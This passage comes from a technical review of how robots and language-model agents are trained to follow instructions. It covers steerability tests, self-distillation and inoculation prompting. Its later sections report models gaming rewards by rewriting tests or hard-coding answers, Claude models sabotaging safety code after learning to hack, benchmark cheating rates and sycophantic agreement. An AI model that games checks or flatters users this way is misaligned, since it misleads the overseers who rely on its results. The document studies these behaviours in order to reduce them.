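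Robots that follow written instructions have done much worse on this kind of test. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian et al., 2026) tested three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they had no reward for following instructions.

The test used ten simulated tasks in the same scene. The robot started one task, the instruction changed at some point, and the score was how often the robot completed the new task. Ten tasks make 90 ordered pairs, and the researchers repeated each switch ten times, so each switching point required 900 runs. All three models completed more than 90% of the tasks when the instruction stayed the same, but their average success rates after a switch were 25%, 30% and 40%.

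Chen and colleagues attribute models' tendency to ignore instructions to the way researchers collect demonstrations. Each recording shows one task with one instruction, so the model can often predict the robot's next action without the text. For example, once the robot's hand is close to the oven door, the model can predict from the images alone that the robot will close it.

Because the full test takes so many runs, they also propose a cheaper measure, the conditional mutual information between actions A and instructions L in a given situation s:

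I(A; L | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | s, L).

The first term is the entropy of the actions when the instruction is unknown, and the second is the average entropy when it is known. Suppose "left" and "right" are equally likely instructions, and a robot obeys either with probability 0.9. If the instruction is unknown, the robot is equally likely to go left or right, so the entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. If the instruction is known, the entropy is 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. If the robot instead goes left 90% of the time regardless of the instruction, the entropy is 0.33 in both cases and the mutual information is zero.

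LCDSP's sampling rule uses only the second term, which is the same for both robots. Sampling by the difference between the two terms would favour settings that change the team's play.

Across several models and training methods, mutual information had a correlation of 0.74 with the full steerability score. But it can be high when a robot reacts strongly to a new instruction and then fails the task. It can also be harmlessly low when two instructions require the same next move, as with "put the bowl in the sink" and "put the bowl on the shelf", which both begin with picking up the bowl.

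*ReSteer* creates the missing examples. A program finds situations in which the instruction has little influence and adds short movements that connect them to demonstrations of other tasks. The robot then practises switching between tasks and is trained further to imitate only the attempts that pass the completion check. Steerability in simulation rose by about 10 percentage points.

The real-robot experiment did not include the practice stage. The paper's text reports a steering success rate of 73%, compared with 33% after ordinary training on demonstrations, but the five individual tests it lists average 84% and 40%. The rate roughly doubled in either case.

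### More detailed commands for robots

A robot that follows instructions reliably can still be hard to control if it understands only vague ones. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained robots to follow commands at several levels of detail. A person can name a whole task or one part of it, describe a movement such as "move left", or give the image coordinates of an object or a path.

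These robots also learn by imitation. The researchers started with existing recordings that had about 38,000 task descriptions, and had other AI models write almost two million more detailed commands for the same recordings. The robot learns to reproduce the recorded movement when it receives any of the matching commands. As with the extra requests in Horizon Forbidden West, the agent learns about several instructions from one piece of experience.

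A person watched the robot and issued new commands as needed, at least two seconds apart, to measure what the commands could achieve. The robot completed nearly 100% of the tasks when the person could use every type of command. It did worse when the person could use only one type, but still better than with the task description alone. Movement commands worked best for tasks about spatial relations, while coordinates worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the robot didn't have to match a name to the object.

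This measure differs from the switching test. A person who sees the robot ignore a command can try another, so a success rate near 100% means that some sequence of commands works, even if the robot doesn't follow every command. The robot's demonstrations also affect how it interprets commands. When told to move left, it tends to move towards an object on the left instead of simply going left.

### Compared with one training run per instruction

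The main saving is in the cost of a new instruction. The table also lists what someone has to prepare before training.

| Method | Cost of a new instruction | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| InstructRL | a full training run | phrases for observations and actions |
| LCDSP | about 0.09 seconds to translate a sentence | a reward for each behaviour and thousands of sentences with matching settings |
| Coachable agents | choosing new numbers | a reward for each style, ranges for the weights and suitable training scenarios |
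| Steerable robot policies | writing a new command | recorded demonstrations with many commands for each |

New instructions take this little effort only if they fall within the range the designer prepared. Suppose a coach tells the LCDSP team to attack down the left wing. None of the ten behaviours distinguishes left from right, but the interpreter always returns a complete set of values. The team would probably play some form of attacking football, and the coach would get no warning that part of the instruction had been ignored. Adding the missing behaviour would take a new reward function, new sentences and more training, which is more work than instructRL needs for a new instruction.

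InstructRL doesn't need a list of behaviours in advance, so it can accept any instruction that the language model can apply to the available descriptions and action phrases. But those descriptions limit which instructions will work. In Hanabi, for example, they include only a single past action. Separate training runs are probably simpler for a designer who needs one or two conventions, but they are useless for a game in which players change their requests every few seconds.

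Another difference is that style rewards remain part of the reward, so the agent may give up points for a style indefinitely, as the football team does when it stops defending. InstructRL's annealed prior mainly affects which of several similarly valued strategies the agent chooses, and has little influence after that.

A designer could combine the two approaches by giving a single Hanabi agent the colour instruction in some games and the rank instruction in others, and using the matching prior in each. The prior would then make training depend on c, without a judge or a separate reward for each behaviour. Both players would have to receive the same instruction, or they would practise with clashing conventions.

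None of these studies tests this combination, and annealing λ could cause a problem. Once λ is close to zero, an agent could use the colour convention in every game, just as the warehouse robot always keeps left, and score as well as one that followed its instructions. The designer would have to check throughout training that changing the instruction still changes how the agent plays.

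## Instructions for agents that are themselves language models

A language model that acts as an agent doesn't need an interpreter or a list of action phrases, because its observations and actions are both text. A person can put the instruction directly in the prompt, which makes the model an instruction-conditioned policy before any reinforcement learning begins. The same network can also supply the prior.

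### One network as agent and prior

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a KL penalty towards a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Both copies normally read the same prompt. If x is the task, c the instruction and y the model's whole answer, the best policy has the same form as in instructRL:

π_λ(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x, c) exp( r(y) / λ ).

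The penalty pulls the model towards the way it responded to the instruction before, rather than towards the instruction itself. Suppose the prompt asks for an answer without bullet points, and the reference policy complies 95% of the time. If the format doesn't affect the reward, the best policy still complies 95% of the time. If answers with bullet points earn 0.2 more and λ is 0.05, their odds rise by a factor of e⁴ ≈ 55, and the model uses bullet points 74% of the time.

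Developers can also give the two copies different prompts, or change the prompt after training. The table shows where the extra text goes in four methods.

| Method | Prompt of the reference or teacher | Agent's prompt in training | Agent's prompt in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reference policy | task and instruction | task and instruction | task and instruction |
| Distillation from an instructed copy | task and extra guidance | task | task |
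| Inoculation prompting | no teacher | task and a request for unwanted behaviour | task |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | no teacher | task and a description of the evaluator | task and a description of a better evaluator |

### Learning from an instructed copy

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same language model for both. Both prompts contain a mathematics problem, but only the teacher's includes a reference solution.

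The student writes an answer, and both copies then calculate the probability of every possible next token at each point in that answer. The teacher writes nothing. If g is the guidance, hₙ the part of the answer before token n, and N the number of tokens, training minimises

(1/N) Σ KL( p(· | x, g, hₙ) ‖ π(· | x, hₙ) ).

Only the student changes. Zhao and colleagues kept the teacher fixed at the initial model because this made training more stable.

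They compared the method with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. GRPO samples several answers to each problem and calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems for three sizes of Qwen3, an open model.

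| Model | Before training | Imitating the solutions | GRPO, best result | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

Self-distillation clearly helped the smallest model. For the two larger models, its lead over GRPO depends on choosing the best checkpoint by its test score, and at step 100 both self-distilled models were slightly behind GRPO's best. On one of the three problem sets, the 8B model scored 45.8% at best with self-distillation, compared with 46.7% with GRPO, although the paper claims that self-distillation matches or exceeds GRPO in every setting.

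The reduction in computation is more convincing. For each problem, self-distillation used one answer of up to 1,024 tokens, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each, or up to 125 times as much text.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the teacher and student could disagree more about stylistic words, such as those that connect steps of reasoning, than about the mathematics, so they capped how much any one token could contribute to the loss. This kept performance from collapsing in their test. A student trained this way learns whatever the guidance changes in the teacher, including its tone, so a designer can't assume that the student will learn only the intended changes.

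### How the loss differs from instructRL's penalty

Removing the reward from instructRL's objective leaves only the KL divergence from the prior, averaged over situations the agent reaches on its own. This is close to the distillation loss, with the instructed teacher as the prior. The Hanabi prior is too crude to copy without a reward, but a language model with a reference solution in its prompt is a much better teacher.

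The student's lack of guidance matters when the guidance varies. Suppose the teacher's prompt contains the colour instruction in half of the games and the rank instruction in the other half, and nothing the student sees indicates which. With the colour instruction, the teacher assigns probability 0.90 to a colour hint, 0.01 to a rank hint and 0.09 to a discard. With the rank instruction, the probabilities of the two hints are swapped.

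Zhao and colleagues' loss puts the teacher first in the KL divergence. The loss, averaged over the guidance, is smallest when the student's policy equals the teacher's average policy, (0.455, 0.455, 0.09). InstructRL puts the agent first, so the policy that minimizes the average divergence is proportional to exp(E[log p]), the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities, which gives about (0.34, 0.34, 0.32). The discard, the third action, becomes much more likely because it is the only action that neither instruction makes very improbable.

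Neither result provides a usable convention. Distillation can build an instruction into the student only if the instruction stays the same throughout training or the student can infer it from the task. Reference solutions vary by problem, but the student sees each problem and can often work out what its solution would suggest.

Zhao and colleagues tested the 1.7B model on one set of problems. Putting the teacher first raised accuracy from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps, while putting the student first raised it only to 37.5%. The order may matter less for other tasks, since it made little difference to the main pattern in a later study of agents.

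Without a reward, the student also has no way to discover that the teacher is wrong. Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, add the reward back. Their teacher is a separate model, usually larger, that has already been through reinforcement learning, so it isn't an instructed copy, but the training signal is close to instructRL's. Leaving out one weighting factor, the advantage of each token is

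A = κ log( p / π ) + ρ A_GRPO,

where p and π are the teacher's and student's probabilities for that token. During training, κ falls and ρ rises. Dividing by ρ shows that κ/ρ plays the role of λ, so this is an annealed KL penalty.

With a 1.7B student in ALFWorld's household tasks, ATOD reached a success rate of 80.5%, compared with 72.7% for distillation alone, 31.3% for GRPO alone and 76.6% for the teacher. A student can therefore outperform its teacher, though none did so in a test of answering questions with a search tool. Switching abruptly from distillation to GRPO halfway through training led to a lower final success rate than ATOD's. Tholl and colleagues had less encouraging results, as their student lost its teacher's skill when they phased the teacher out. ATOD may have done better because its schedule can keep κ above zero.

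The omitted factor gives more weight to turns where the student disagrees with the teacher or is uncertain. Disagreement alone can mislead late in an episode because both models are then reading a history full of the student's mistakes. Their predictions can become similar even though the student hasn't learned what to do.

### Learning from the student's mistakes

An agent's history consists of many actions, each made up of many tokens. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) varied separately whether the student or the teacher wrote the history and which of them wrote the current action. In all four combinations, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the current action.

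The teacher and student started as the same model, but only the teacher received guidance. For a household task that involves heating an object, the guidance was that the object must be hot before the agent delivers it and that the agent should keep handling the same object. People and larger models, including GPT-5.4, helped write this guidance, so the student gained some knowledge from outside the original model.

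The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B on new tasks. The model answers questions with data tools in ToolQA, does office work across several applications in OfficeBench, and looks for a suitable product in an online shop in WebShop.

| History | Current action | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 17.2% | 7.0% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Teacher | teacher | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
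| Student | teacher | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Teacher | student | 79.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Student | student | 74.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 58.9% |

Distillation in any form accounts for most of the improvement. Across three models and four environments, combining the student's history with the teacher's action was best in 10 of 12 cases, but it never beat taking both from the teacher by more than four points. Taking both from the student, as Zhao and colleagues did for single answers, was worst in all 12.

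A student's history gives the teacher more mistakes to correct. More than 80% of the examples with a student's history contained an earlier uncorrected error, compared with fewer than 20% of those with a teacher's history. But the teacher is less likely to act appropriately if the student has already started a bad action. After a student's error, 80.2% of the actions from Qwen3-8B's teacher were appropriate when it wrote the whole action, compared with 56.2% when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command.

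The student's own actions were still useful in moderation. For Qwen3-14B, an equal mixture of all four combinations beat the best single one by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Gao and colleagues improved on the equal mixture by putting most of the examples written entirely by the teacher early in training and most of those written entirely by the student late. This resembles annealing, since the teacher's influence on what the student practises is greatest at the start.

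These experiments are good evidence that a model can keep the benefit of guidance after the text is removed. However, all of the guidance helped the student succeed, and neither study tests an instruction to choose one of several equally good strategies. If the teacher's prompt always contained the same convention, training with the same loss should be able to teach it to the student.

### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

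Developers use distillation to try to keep an instruction's effect after removing its text. In inoculation prompting, by contrast, they explicitly ask for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then remove the request afterwards in the hope that the behaviour will disappear with it.

Inoculation prompting is meant for training data or rewards that encourage something the developer doesn't want. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that hard-code the answer to a visible test instead of solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the intended task. To inoculate the training data, they kept the solutions the same but asked in the prompt for code that passes only the given test.

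After the request was removed, models trained with it hacked less and solved more problems than a model trained without it. Models trained with two of the four requests solved more problems than before training, although every solution in the training data was a hack. Wichers and colleagues suggest that these models still learned from the examples to write correct syntax and follow instructions.

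This might work because each example changes the model less. Suppose the model chooses between an honest solution and a hack, and gives the hack a probability q. Training on the hack raises its log-odds in proportion to 1 − q. If q is 0.01 with the ordinary prompt, the increase is proportional to 0.99. If the request has already raised q to 0.9, the increase is proportional to only 0.1, so the example does less to make the model hack in general.

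This fits another of their findings, that requests which produced more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. But the explanation can't be complete, because none of the requests made the untrained Qwen 2 model hack at all, and they still worked as inoculation.

The method can also depend on small differences in wording. In a task where the user proposes an answer to an arithmetic problem, telling the model to "behave as if" the answer was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. In two of their four settings, Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training.

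Every training prompt contains the request, so the data doesn't specify what the model should do without it. Inoculation relies on the model treating the request as the reason for the behaviour. If the model ignores the request, as the warehouse robot can ignore "keep left" when only deliveries earn reward, it will hack whether or not the prompt contains the request.

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

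Wichers and colleagues tested only models trained to imitate fixed solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, so asking it for bad behaviour also changes the answers it learns from.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with a number puzzle in *Countdown-Code*. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns one file with its solution and another with the program that tests the solution. It earns the training reward if the test passes, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to accept anything. The researchers can check separately whether the solution is right.

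Researchers first trained models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% were hacks. Reinforcement learning then made hacking a dominant strategy for some models. Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3% of the puzzles when it always chose its most probable next token.

To inoculate the models, Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence to the training prompt that described the loophole and said that using it would make the test pass. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then used the loophole nearly 100% of the time in training, but almost never did after the researchers removed the sentence.

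But a model that hacks nearly every puzzle gets little practice at solving them. The share of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B really solved fell early in training and recovered only partly. Reducing the reward for detected hacks let this share keep rising. Removing the hacks from the initial training data worked best. The model then hacked almost no puzzles and solved about 78% of them.

For reinforcement learning, Wichers and colleagues had instead proposed that the model write its answers with the ordinary prompt and that the developer add the request only when training on those answers. The model could then keep practising the real task, which Khalifa and colleagues' procedure mostly prevented.

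Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside programming. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that Claude models which had learned to hack programming tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. They used inoculation prompting in this setting too. Africa and Holmes report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) that Anthropic has since used the technique in high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

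Other results from 2026 are less favourable. Africa and Holmes report that Wong, Engels and Nanda, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, found only partial protection in reinforcement learning. This is compatible with the near-zero rate in Countdown-Code, because that rate comes from two models, one simple game and a sentence that described the exact loophole. Developers of more complicated agents may not know every loophole in advance.

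They also report that Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, attribute part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt. A model may associate what it learns with a constant sentence, whatever that sentence means, and show less of what it learned when the sentence is missing. Meaning probably matters too, because in Wichers and colleagues' programming test, unrelated instructions such as not to write C# did much worse than requests to hack. Khalifa and colleagues compared only the presence and absence of their sentence, so their result can't separate the effect of its meaning from the effect of having a fixed prompt.

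### A request that any user can type

An inoculated model may still misbehave when asked to. Africa and Holmes tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on hard-coded programming solutions, using a version of inoculation that also mixes clean examples into the training data. With ordinary prompts, the inoculated model hard-coded solutions to 4.9% of new problems, compared with 96.3% for a model trained without inoculation or clean examples. When given the request used in training, the inoculated model hard-coded 75.6%, compared with 31.5% for the original model given the same request.

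Triggering misaligned behaviour may not require an exact match to the training request. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Misalignment* that sentences with a similar form could trigger it even when they meant the opposite.

Africa and Holmes replaced the English request with a new token that users can't type. They trained the token to stand for the unwanted behaviour while keeping the rest of the model fixed, then used it as the request, and removed it from the deployed model. They tested this by training Qwen on reckless advice about extreme sports. When the English request was typed afterwards, 32% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if Qwen had been trained with the ordinary method, compared with 0.1% if it had been trained with the new token.

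The token worked less well in other cases. It failed to prevent harassment and agreement with wrong answers, and one of the three models lost part of the useful behaviour it was supposed to learn. When the researchers put the token back, the reckless advice returned, so the model had not forgotten the behaviour. Someone with access to the model's weights could also recover it in other ways.

### Describing the evaluator

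In evaluation-conditioned training, the prompt describes how the evaluator judges answers, including the evaluator's faults, instead of requesting bad behaviour. Afterwards, the developer describes a better evaluator than any used in training.

Harris, Corra and colleagues tested this in two small experiments in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). In the first, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on political articles written from four progressive or conservative perspectives, with each article labeled by perspective. When they changed the label to "UNBIASED", the model gave an even-handed response to 64.8% of pairs of opposing requests. The rate was 49.8% when they trained on the same articles without labels and 49.4% when they shuffled the labels.

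The comparison with shuffled labels shows that the improvement depended on correct descriptions, not just on extra text. But the original model scored 82.0%, so the method recovered less than half of the performance lost to the biased articles. A Claude model judged the responses and a related one wrote the training articles, which could have favoured some results.

In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. A label in the prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility score s, which was between 0.5 and 1.5. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing.

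Without the label, this is another case where the reward doesn't determine the best strategy. If s is spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as correcting it. The label breaks the tie, because correcting the answer earns more when s is below 1 and agreeing earns more when s is above 1.

After training with labels, the model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers on average when given a label of 0% suggestibility, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, but in the other three it stayed about as agreeable as the original model.

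The 0% label never appeared in training, but honesty already received more reward at every score between 0.5 and 1, so the model only had to continue a pattern for which it had been rewarded. Harris and colleagues eventually hope to describe an evaluator that can detect errors no training evaluator could, which is a much harder test. They present both experiments as a proof of concept.

### Limits stated in the prompt

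Khalifa and colleagues tried to prevent hacking by forbidding it in the prompt during reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been trained on the contaminated solutions. Two versions of the prompt told the model not to change the test file, and both brought hacking below 20%. However, the model solved only about 40% of the puzzles with the milder version and ended up solving none with the stricter one. A low rate of violations can therefore mean that an agent has stopped doing the task, so developers need to measure task performance as well.

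Much stronger models cheat on programming tests too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains tests that a model can pass only by cheating. On realistic variants of these tasks, the leading models of the time cheated in up to 76% of cases. The benchmark is built to expose cheating, so it doesn't measure how often agents in everyday use exceed their instructions.

Like a KL penalty, an instruction in a prompt makes some actions less probable without ruling them out. For the puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the testing program in a file that the model can read but not edit, so that it can't pass by rewriting the test.
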